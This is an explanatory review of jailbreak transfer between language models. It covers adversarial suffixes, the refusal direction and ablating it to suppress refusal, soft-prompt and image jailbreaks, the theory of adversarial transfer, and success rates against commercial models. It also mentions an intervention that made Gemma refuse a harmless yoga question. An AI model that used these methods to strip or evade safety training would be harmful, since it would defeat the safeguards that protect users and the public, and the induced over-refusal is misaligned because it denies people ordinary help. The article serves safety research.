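# Transferable jailbreaks as evidence for shared safety mechanisms in language models

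## What jailbreak transfer is and what could explain it

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreak transfer occurs when a jailbreak found on one model, the source model, also works on another, the target model. This can happen even when the two models come from different companies and differ in size, design and training. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed jailbreaks on small models whose weights anyone can download. Some of these jailbreaks also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers had never seen.

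A jailbreak that transfers from an open model to a closed one has several possible explanations. The models may share something inside, perhaps a common mechanism for refusing. In that case, the transfer could be indirect evidence about the closed model's internal computations, which outsiders cannot inspect. But both models may instead have learned from the same text, or they may process ordinary language in similar ways. The prompt may also be one that would work on almost any model with the usual safety training.

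### How a model comes to refuse

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. As *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes, developers usually start with pretraining, in which they train the model to predict the next token across a massive body of unlabelled text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. One complete training of a base model is called a pretraining run. Two runs on identical data produce different models because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, and because graphics chips carry out the arithmetic with small irregularities.

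Next, in post-training, the developer fine-tunes the base model on examples of good replies and then, typically, on pairs of replies in which one is better than the other. The model learns to follow instructions and to keep to its role in a dialogue, where a chat template marks each turn with special tokens. Post-training also includes safety training, whose examples include harmful requests that the model should refuse. Training on these examples makes the model tend to refuse similar requests.

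Transfer tests on closed systems are harder to interpret because refusal is only one of several safeguards in a commercial product. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. A jailbreak that could overcome the model's refusal training may still fail on a commercial chatbot because a separate filter blocks the input or output, and that failure would not be evidence of how the model itself refuses.

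### Suffixes and human-written prompts

Jailbreaks come in two broad kinds. An adversarial suffix is a short, usually meaningless string, found by automated search, that the attacker appends to an otherwise unchanged request. A human-written jailbreak is normally readable, and it either surrounds the request with a role-play or special instructions or puts it into an unusual form such as a code. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) covers both kinds by defining an attack on a request *P*, which the model has learned to refuse, as any modified prompt *P′* meant to elicit an on-topic answer to *P*.

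Transfer is easier to explain for readable prompts than for gibberish suffixes, because both models understand the language a readable prompt uses. If a search on one model produced a gibberish suffix, one would expect the suffix to exploit some quirk of that model and fail on others. This is why suffixes are so prominent in arguments about shared internals.

Researchers usually measure success by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person or another language model) counts as harmful compliance. A success counts as transfer only if it depends on the jailbreak, and models sometimes comply with harmful requests without one. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes from its transfer charts every request that the target model already answers without a suffix.

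### Many requests or many models

A jailbreak is universal if it works on many different harmful requests, even if only on one model, and transferable if it works on more than one model, even if only for one request. Some jailbreaks are both. Zou and colleagues were looking for suffixes of this kind, so they put both adjectives in their title. Ball and colleagues use "transfer" for either property. They call success on new requests within one model "intra-model transfer" and success on a new model "inter-model transfer".

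Only a jailbreak's success on a new model is direct evidence of what two models have in common. If one suffix jailbreaks a model on a hundred kinds of request, that suggests the model's refusals on those topics depend on something shared that a single intervention can disrupt, but it does not show whether other models work the same way. A jailbreak that works for one request on five models may succeed because all five happen to guard that topic weakly. Success across many requests and many models is harder to attribute to a peculiarity of the requests or the models.

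Public reporting on jailbreaks is mostly about universality. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, defines universal jailbreaks as those that consistently bypass safeguards across a wide variety of harmful queries, and reports one that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testing organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000. This is compatible with the AI Frontiers report, since a jailbreak can exist and still be expensive to find. Neither report shows whether a jailbreak found on one model would work on another.

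The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system the institute tested remained open to some form of bypass. This does not by itself show transfer, because each system may have needed a different bypass.

### Activations and the refusal direction

Determining whether two models refuse in the same way requires some account of how a single model refuses. The most widely used account comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024).

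As a model processes a prompt, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Each layer adds to the vector it receives and passes on the sum, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's output. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number in the vector, commonly several thousand. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that a text's position along a direction corresponds to, for example, how positive its sentiment is or what language it is in.

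Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction connected with refusal. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, ran a model on all of them, and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the user's instruction. At that point the model has processed the whole request and has not begun to reply. They then subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones:

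$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$ when the model reads instruction $t$. This method, called difference-in-means, gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while barely changing the model's answers to harmless ones. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might only encode the opening words of a stock refusal. The selected vector, $\mathbf{r}$, is the model's refusal direction.

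A difference between averages could be a mere by-product of refusal, with no influence on it, so the researchers intervened on the direction in two ways. To remove it, they took each activation $\mathbf{x}$ and subtracted whatever part of it lay along the direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

The vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length one, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ is the distance that $\mathbf{x}$ extends along it. They did this at every layer and every token, which leaves the model unable to represent anything along that direction. To add the direction, they shifted the activations at one layer only, the layer from which $\mathbf{r}$ came:

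$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

They ran both experiments on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). In the removal experiment, the unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made them refuse less often and produce unsafe answers. The addition experiment used 100 harmless instructions, which chat models ordinarily answer, and adding the direction made the models refuse them. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for three physical benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

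Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their own figures put some limits on the claim that it is necessary. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, removing the direction gave an attack success rate of 79.2% for Qwen 7B but only 22.6% for Llama 2 7B and 4.4% for Llama 2 70B. Those runs included each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Without the system prompt, the Llama 2 figures rose to 79.9% and 62.9%. So when Llama 2 was given safety instructions, it seems to have had some way of refusing that did not depend on this direction. The wording of the instructions does not fully explain the effect, because Qwen models given the Llama 2 system prompt stayed about as easy to break as before.

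General damage to the models does not explain the results. In the largest model of each family, removal changed scores on three common tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 percentage points. However, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions, fell somewhat.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two sets of instructions differ in both harmfulness and refusal, and subtracting one average from the other cannot separate these properties. Arditi and colleagues note that "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Gemma's warning about yoga fits that reading, since the model behaved as though the request were hazardous. The ambiguity matters for transfer because a representation of danger could come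 largely from pretraining, whereas a representation of the decision to refuse would more plausibly come from post-training.

The basic result has held up on newer open models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) repeats both interventions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using a direction computed from prompts the models had refused and prompts they had not. Removing the direction again reduces refusal, and adding it increases refusal. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, applied the harmful-minus-harmless method to Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2 and examined which parts of each model write the direction into the activations. Intervening on between 28% and 48% of the components before the chosen layer reproduced 88% to 101% of the full effect. Intervening on the remaining components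 instead had almost no effect in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4-mini but a noticeable one in Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small 3.2, which apparently build the direction with more redundancy. Refusal may also involve more than one direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, report several distinct directions that all have much the same effect when added.

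None of this yet establishes a mechanism common to different models. Arditi and colleagues computed a separate refusal vector for each of their 13 models. These vectors can't be compared directly, because activation spaces differ in their number of dimensions, and even where the numbers match, the axes of one model's space have no fixed relation to the axes of another's. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) note in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that studies of refusal have mostly found this structure in each model separately. Models that each have a refusal direction could still differ in which inputs trigger refusal and which inputs defeat it, and those differences determine whether a jailbreak transfers.

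### Four explanations and their predictions

The later version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, by Angell and colleagues, presents three competing explanations for transfer: a quirk of safety training, an artifact of model families, or a deeper property of how models learn to represent things. A fourth explanation, from the work of Wei and colleagues, is that the cause lies in the prompts.

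The first possible explanation is that models share a refusal mechanism. Post-training would give each model much the same internal mechanism for refusing, and a jailbreak would work by disabling it. The refusal direction is the natural candidate, and Arditi and colleagues found one suffix that suppressed it in one small model. If this explanation is right, transfer should be strongest between models with similar refusal training, even if their pretraining had little in common. Jailbreaks that look nothing alike should all reduce activation along the refusal direction. And because the mechanism comes from post-training, a developer who repeated the pretraining on the same data and then applied the same post-training should get a model with the same weaknesses.

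Angell and colleagues favour shared general representations as the explanation for transfer. They start from the platonic representation hypothesis, which proposes that models trained on different data for different purposes converge on similar representations of the world. If a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how one model represents the prompt as a whole, a second model that represents prompts similarly should have a similar flaw. They measure similarity by how far two models agree on which inputs lie close together in their activation spaces, using only harmless instructions so that refusal does not affect the result. The most similar pairs should show the most transfer, whether or not they come from the same developer. Different jailbreaks could exploit different flaws, so their internal effects need not match, but any one jailbreak should act in much the same way in two similar models.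 A retrained model should keep the weaknesses to the extent that its representations resemble the original's.

Shared training data or ancestry would be a more mundane explanation. Two models can share a base model or much of their pretraining text, or one can be trained on the other's output. Zou and colleagues raised this last possibility. Their attack succeeded much more often against OpenAI's GPT models than against the other commercial systems, and they had built it on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's replies. If this explanation is right, jailbreaks should transfer better between related models than between unrelated ones. The explanation is compatible with different accounts of what happens to the activations. Its prediction about retraining depends on whether the data or the chance details of a particular run matter more. If the data matter more, a second run on the same data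 should produce the same weaknesses. If the details of the run matter more, weaknesses should pass to models built on the same base model but largely fail to reappear when someone trains a new base model from scratch.

The remaining explanation does not require the two models to be especially similar. Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. The first is that developers train a model for several goals, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. The second is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to read and answer a request in a form for which it saw no examples of refusal. Both failures result from the usual way of building a chat model, so a prompt that exploits either could work on any model built that way. Transfer should then depend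 mainly on the strength of the prompt and the weakness of the target, rather than on how similar the two models are. The prompt's effect inside the model should vary with the failure it exploits, and retraining should change little.

| Explanation | Which pairs should transfer most | Do different jailbreaks have the same internal effect? | Do weaknesses survive retraining on the same data? |
|---|---|---|---|
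| Shared refusal mechanism | Models with similar refusal training | Yes, a drop along the refusal direction | Yes, if post-training is also the same |
| Shared general representations | Models that represent ordinary text alike | Not necessarily, but one jailbreak acts alike in similar models | As far as the new run arrives at similar representations |
| Shared training data or ancestry | Models with common data, a common base model, or one trained on the other's output | No prediction | Yes if the data matter; much less if the particular run does |
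| Shared prompt features | No special pairs; strong prompts and weak targets | No, it varies with the failure exploited | Yes |

These explanations can be true together, partly because they concern different stages of the same process, so evidence for one is seldom evidence against the others. Common training data may give two models similar representations. Refusal training may then build on a representation of danger learned in pretraining, which would make the two models' refusal mechanisms similar as well. A role-play prompt might succeed because it sets instruction-following against safety, and that conflict might show up inside the model as a drop in activation along the refusal direction.

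The overlap also makes correlations hard to interpret. If transfer is strongest between models with similar general representations, those models may also have similar refusal mechanisms, and the correlation alone cannot show which similarity causes the transfer. Comparisons that hold one factor fixed and change another are more informative. Chang and colleagues, for example, trained 150 small models to compare two pretraining runs on the same data, each followed by the same safety training.

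Representation similarity is symmetric, meaning that model A is as similar to model B as B is to A. If jailbreaks transfer much more often from A to B than from B to A, similarity alone cannot explain the transfer. Part of the difference must come from how strong each source model's jailbreaks are or how well each target model resists them.

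## What theory says transfer can and cannot show

Treating transfer as evidence about models' internals assumes that two models that respond alike to an unusual input also process it alike. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) examines this assumption in a mathematical model that can be solved completely. The model has two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently. Any change to the input therefore affects both outputs in the same way, but the same change made directly to each network's representation usually affects the outputs differently.

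### Two networks with the same outputs

Call the networks A and B. Network A turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi_A(x)$ of $H$ numbers. This vector is its representation of the input, and corresponds to an activation in a language model. The network then multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f_A(x) = \mathbf{w}_A \cdot \phi_A(x)$$

Network B holds the same information in different coordinates. Let $Q$ be any invertible matrix, meaning a linear transformation that one can undo. Network B's representation and weights are

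$$\phi_B(x) = Q^{-1}\phi_A(x), \qquad \mathbf{w}_B = Q^{\top}\mathbf{w}_A$$

The weights of B exactly compensate for the change of coordinates, so the outputs agree:

$$f_B(x) = (Q^{\top}\mathbf{w}_A)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi_A(x)) = \mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\,Q\,Q^{-1}\phi_A(x) = f_A(x)$$

Now suppose an attacker changes the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$. By the same calculation, $f_B(x+\delta) = f_A(x+\delta)$ for every $\delta$ and every invertible $Q$. An attack on the input that works on A therefore works equally well on B.

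An attacker with access to the inside of the networks could instead add a vector $\mathbf{d}$ to the representation. In network A this changes the output by $\mathbf{w}_A\cdot\mathbf{d}$. Adding the same vector in network B changes the output by

$$\mathbf{w}_B\cdot\mathbf{d} = (Q^{\top}\mathbf{w}_A)\cdot\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{w}_A\cdot(Q\mathbf{d})$$

The attack does the same harm to both networks only if $\mathbf{w}_A\cdot(Q\mathbf{d}) = \mathbf{w}_A\cdot\mathbf{d}$. A single vector $\mathbf{d}$ may satisfy this by chance, but every vector satisfies it only if $Q^{\top}\mathbf{w}_A = \mathbf{w}_A$, which means that both networks read their output from the same direction.

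For example, suppose that the representations have two dimensions and that A's output is the first number in its representation, so $\mathbf{w}_A = (1, 0)$. If A represents some input as $(3, 5)$, its output is 3. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, B represents the same input as $(5, -3)$ and has weights $(0, -1)$, so its output is also 3. A change to the input that moves A's representation to $(4, 5)$ moves B's to $(5, -4)$, and both outputs rise to 4. But if the attacker adds $(1, 0)$ directly to each representation, A's output rises to 4 while B's stays at 3, because B's weight on the first number is 0.

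A quarter turn is an extreme case, so Gupta and colleagues also calculate what happens on average when $Q$ is a random rotation (possibly combined with a reflection). They assume that the attacker adds whichever vector of a given length changes A's output most. That vector points along $\mathbf{w}_A$. The transfer ratio $R$ is the resulting change in B's output divided by the change in A's:

$$R = \frac{\mathbf{w}_A\cdot(Q\mathbf{w}_A)}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_A\rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

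Here $\theta$ is the angle between $\mathbf{w}_A$ and its rotated copy. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the ratio is almost always close to zero. Its average is exactly zero, because the attack is as likely to push B's output the wrong way as the right way. Its expected size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

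With 4,096 dimensions, a common width for language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the expected size of the ratio is about 0.012, so network B would typically undergo about 1% of the change that the attacker caused in A. As the number of dimensions grows, the expected size shrinks only in proportion to one over its square root, but the chance of substantial transfer shrinks exponentially. At 4,096 dimensions, the bound from Gupta and colleagues puts the chance that the ratio reaches 0.1 in either direction below one in 300 million.

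A jailbreak prompt changes the input, and in this model such changes transfer whatever $Q$ is, so seeing one transfer reveals nothing about $Q$. Transfer of text jailbreaks is therefore evidence that two language models have similar input-output behaviour, at least on prompts of that kind, but does not by itself establish that they have similar internal geometry.

"Similar geometry" can mean that two models use nearly the same coordinates, so that a vector taken from one has the same meaning in the other. It can also mean that they place the same inputs close together while using different coordinates. A rotation removes only the first kind of similarity because it preserves all distances. Angell and colleagues' measure of representation similarity would therefore score a model and its rotated copy as perfectly similar. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others can change the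 distances too, yet the outputs of A and B would still match. Text jailbreaks could therefore, in principle, transfer perfectly without either kind of similarity.

The derivation assumes that A and B agree on every possible input, including adversarial ones, so the transfer of input attacks follows directly from the assumption. This limitation matters for language models because two real chat models may agree on nearly all ordinary requests and still respond differently to a string of gibberish. The derivation does not explain why they should agree on such inputs. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation.

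### Tests on image classifiers and language models

To see whether trained networks behave this way, Gupta and colleagues began with image classifiers. They trained ten copies of ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The copies differed only in their random seed, and each classified about 95% of images correctly. The researchers took 20 images from one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. They applied the change either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers.

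Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other copies as on the source networks used to find them, or slightly less well. Changes to the activations worked on the source networks but mostly failed on the others. Some attacks on the earliest layer tested did transfer partially, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much there. Allowing larger changes made the attacks stronger on the source network but did not improve transfer. Using up to seven source networks did not seem to help either.

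For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors fed into a model where word vectors normally enter. These vectors don't correspond to any text. The researchers optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors on one model and then inserted them into others. The vectors only fit models of equal width, so the comparisons were made within three groups, containing eight models in all from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Each attack was repeated five times. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how much useful help it gave with the harmful request.

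The soft prompts could jailbreak the model they were made for, but very few had any effect on another model. The derivation predicts this, but the attacks varied widely in strength from one run to the next even on the source models, which Gupta and colleagues say limits their conclusions. They also did not try text suffixes on the same eight models, relying instead on earlier results from Zou and colleagues, who used different models and a different measure of success.

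Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three different datasets and saved it at intervals, which gave them 13 versions including the original. Soft prompts made on one version consistently worked on others, often as well as on the source version.

The researchers then compared the models' activations on 100 samples of web text, using two measures. Average cosine similarity measures how closely two models' vectors for the same text align in direction, so it depends on the coordinates. Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among the 100 samples in one model with the pattern in the other, and rotating either model's activations does not change it.

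| Pairs of models | Average cosine similarity | CKA | Did soft prompts transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one Llama model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Consistently |
| Independently developed models | Below 0.05 | From about 0.4 to 0.99 | Almost never |

Some unrelated models had nearly the same pattern of similarities, yet soft prompts almost never transferred between them. This fits the derivation, in which a transplanted vector works only if the two models share coordinates, and a shared pattern is not enough. However, the experiment does not isolate geometry as the cause, because the 13 versions also had the same pretraining and short fine-tuning had changed their weights only a little. They were therefore alike in almost every way that could affect transfer.

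### Why image jailbreaks failed to transfer

Gupta and colleagues tried to explain why image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between vision-language models, which answer questions about images as well as text. Many of these models combine a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, with an existing language model. A small network called a projector converts the vectors into a form the language model can use. Adversarial images were already known to transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks between language models, so image jailbreaks had seemed likely to transfer between models that combine the two.

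Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this on more than 40 open models. They optimised each image on either one model or a group of eight. Every image jailbroke all the models it was optimised on, and worked on harmful requests not used to optimise it. The images had little or no effect on other models. It made no difference whether the source and target shared a vision encoder or a language model, or whether the language model had safety training. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reports the same failure to transfer in Chameleon, a family of models that process image and text together from the start and have no separate projector.

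The exceptions in Schaeffer and colleagues' study involved nearly identical models. Four models started from the same weights, and three of them received extra training data. An image made on the fourth model partly transferred to the other three. The language model Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the replies were, and the three targets' scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the source. Transfer also weakened as a single model continued to train. An image made after the model's first pass through the data raised its score after the third pass to only about 40%, from roughly 30% without an attack. Images made on eight close relatives of a target reached nearly the maximum score.

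One closely related model resisted even those jailbreaks. Its developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model, whereas the other models' developers had trained both together from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends critically on how image information enters the language model.

They also suggest that the search for a jailbreak image has too much freedom. There are roughly $10^{100}$ possible 20-token suffixes, but around $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of the size they used. With so many images, a search can almost always find one that suits the peculiarities of the source models. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models at once took no longer than jailbreaking one.

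Gupta and colleagues develop the idea about the projector, arguing that all these models share text as a form of input, whereas each language model receives images through its own projector. For the language model, changing an image then resembles changing the model's own internal representation. To test the text half of this argument, they searched for adversarial suffixes on two of 16 vision-language models at a time and tried the suffixes on the other 14 without showing any image.

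The suffixes transferred, in some cases with an attack success rate of 100%, but a single suffix could succeed every time on one target and never on another. Transfer seemed somewhat stronger when the target contained the same language model as the source, while sharing a vision encoder seemed to make little difference. Some successful suffixes produced harmful replies unlike the ones the search had aimed for, which suggests that they had weakened refusal more generally rather than just forcing a particular opening.

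Measurements of activations support the image half of the argument. Immediately after the projector, no two models had similar vectors for the same images. By the last layer, models containing the same language model represented the images very similarly. When the researchers optimised changes directly to the projector's output, the attacks did transfer. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, concludes that alignment between representations determines whether attacks transfer, and reports that aligning them restores transfer for both image jailbreaks and attacks on a language model's activations.

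Pixels are part of the input, so if two vision-language models computed the same function of text and image, the derivation would predict perfect transfer of image jailbreaks, whatever their projectors did. These jailbreaks fail to transfer, so the models must respond differently to adversarial images. The contrast between text and images is therefore better described as a difference in behaviour, with models responding similarly to strange text much more often than to strange images. Separate projectors are a plausible reason, but they cannot be the whole reason if Chameleon models, which have none, show the same failure.

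*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports image jailbreaks that transfer strongly between different models, so the failure to transfer is not general to images. The negative result of 2024 is also weaker evidence about refusal than it first appears, because some of the models had no safety training and took just as long to attack as the safety-trained ones.

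### Predictive but fragile features

The derivation leaves open why separately trained models should make the same mistakes on strange inputs. That question is older than language models. Researchers had long known that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it, and that other classifiers often mislabel the altered photograph too. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace this to patterns in the training data.

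They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label, so that the average of $y\,f(x)$ is above zero by some margin. It is robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst small change available:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

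A feature can be useful without being robust. The shape of a cat's ears is both. A faint texture common in photographs of cats may be equally useful, but a tiny change to the pixels can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both kinds of feature. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same fragile textures, and a change that reverses one of those textures will mislead both classifiers.

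To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. For each image, they chose a new class at random, altered the image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

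The new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Ordinary training gave 95.3% and 96.6%. If the invisible adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the new classifier should have done no better than guessing, so they contained information that holds true of real photographs.

Some visible information might have leaked into the new labels. The researchers therefore also ran a version in which every image in a class got the label of one fixed other class, so that everything visible pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 43.7% and 64.4%, still far above what a classifier relying on visible features could have achieved.

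To study transfer, the researchers then trained five different network designs on the misleading images, which they had made using one network, a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. We would expect this if transfer depends on learning the same fragile features, though five designs are a small sample.

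The account does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes that do not transfer and from which no classifier can learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. There is no reason to expect an attack that exploits such a blind spot to work on a model with different weights.

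Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions for different features then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates others. An attacker can exploit this interference. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) prove for a simplified setting that if one model's features are a rotated copy of another's, the same change to the input is the best attack on both.

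They then trained small artificial networks whose inputs were correlated to different degrees. Stronger correlations forced networks with different random seeds towards the same arrangement of features, up to rotation. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements varied and attacks transferred 5% of the time. The rate rose to 33% when inputs were correlated in pairs and to 98% when they were correlated across all the classes.

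All of these networks performed their task with more than 95% accuracy, so similar behaviour on ordinary inputs was not enough for attacks to transfer. The arrangement of features made a large difference. This complicates the lesson from Gupta and colleagues. Text transfer does not logically require similar geometry, but similar geometry may be a common reason that trained networks agree on adversarial inputs. But the evidence comes from toy networks and image classifiers, and Stevinson and colleagues show only that interference can produce the vulnerability, not that every vulnerability comes from it.

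The general argument about data is the part of this work that applies most readily to text. Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so they may pick up the same useful but unreliable cues about what a request means or how a conversation is likely to continue. A suffix that looks like gibberish could contain some of those cues. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) tried to show something similar, that adversarial suffixes contain meaningful features.

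The details apply less well to jailbreaks. An adversarial change to a photograph is nearly invisible, while a suffix adds a visible string of tokens. An altered image also keeps its correct label, whereas refusal is a policy that developers teach in post-training. Fragile features of the pretraining text could explain why two models misread the same prompt, but not, by themselves, why the misreading stops both models from refusing. If some suffixes exploit flaws specific to one model's weights, different suffixes may need different explanations, and perhaps only the transferable ones reflect anything models share.

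### Which observations can separate the explanations

Several quite different accounts, then, make transfer unsurprising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) describes the general rule for such cases: one judges hypotheses by how probable they make the evidence. A doctor who suspects either a brain tumour or a minor stroke asks how well each would account for the patient's symptoms. A symptom that is equally likely under both gives no reason to prefer one. Bayes' theorem expresses this for two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ and a piece of evidence $e$:

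$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid e)}{P(h_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid h_1)}{P(e \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

The last fraction is how much more plausible $h_1$ was than $h_2$ before the evidence, and the fraction on the left is how much more plausible it is afterwards. The evidence affects the result only through the middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the relative plausibility unchanged.

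Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance under each of the four explanations for jailbreak transfer that some jailbreaks will transfer between two companies' models. Observing such a transfer then has a likelihood ratio of 1 for any two of the explanations, so it doesn't favor either one. More observations of the same kind don't help, because each also has a ratio of 1 and their product is still 1.

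Transfer does count against the hypothesis that each model's weaknesses are unique to it. Under that hypothesis, transfer might have only a 5% chance, and the likelihood ratio against it would be 18. The existence of transfer alone is therefore good evidence that models share something relevant, but it does little to show what they share.

None of the explanations is precise enough to imply an exact probability, so these numbers should not be taken as measurements. Usually we can say only that an observation is more likely under one explanation than another. Comparing ratios from different kinds of study is even harder. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that data support whichever hypothesis makes them more likely, but according to *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022), he later noted that the same ratio may not mean equally strong evidence in every application.

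Tests that look at the pattern of transfer are more informative. Gupta and colleagues' results contain a hint that text suffixes transfer better between vision-language models that contain the same language model. The other three explanations all predict this, but an explanation based only on the prompts and on how weak each target is gives no reason to expect it. The hint therefore counts slightly against that explanation, unless the matching targets merely happened to be easy to break. It does not help to choose among the other three, because models built on the same language model share its refusal training, representations and data.

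Distinguishing between a shared refusal mechanism, shared general representations and shared ancestry requires models that share only one of these, or an experiment that changes one of them. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that training one model to imitate another on harmless prompts alone made jailbreaks transfer more often. A shared refusal mechanism gives no obvious reason to expect this, since the training included no harmful requests. Shared general representations predict it, but so does shared ancestry, because the imitating model has learned from the other model's output.

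## Tests of the same jailbreaks on many models

Researchers have to try the same jailbreaks on many models to find out which ones share weaknesses. Zou and colleagues published the best-known early test in 2023. The models they attacked are now obsolete, but later work on transfer still uses their figures as a starting point.

They made two suffixes on the open models Vicuna 7B and 13B, and a third on those two together with Guanaco 7B and 13B. An automated search replaced the suffix's tokens one at a time to make the source models more likely to begin their replies by agreeing to help. The search used 25 harmful requests, and the researchers then tried the suffixes on 388 others. These are the attack success rates on five closed models:

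| Target model | No suffix | Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

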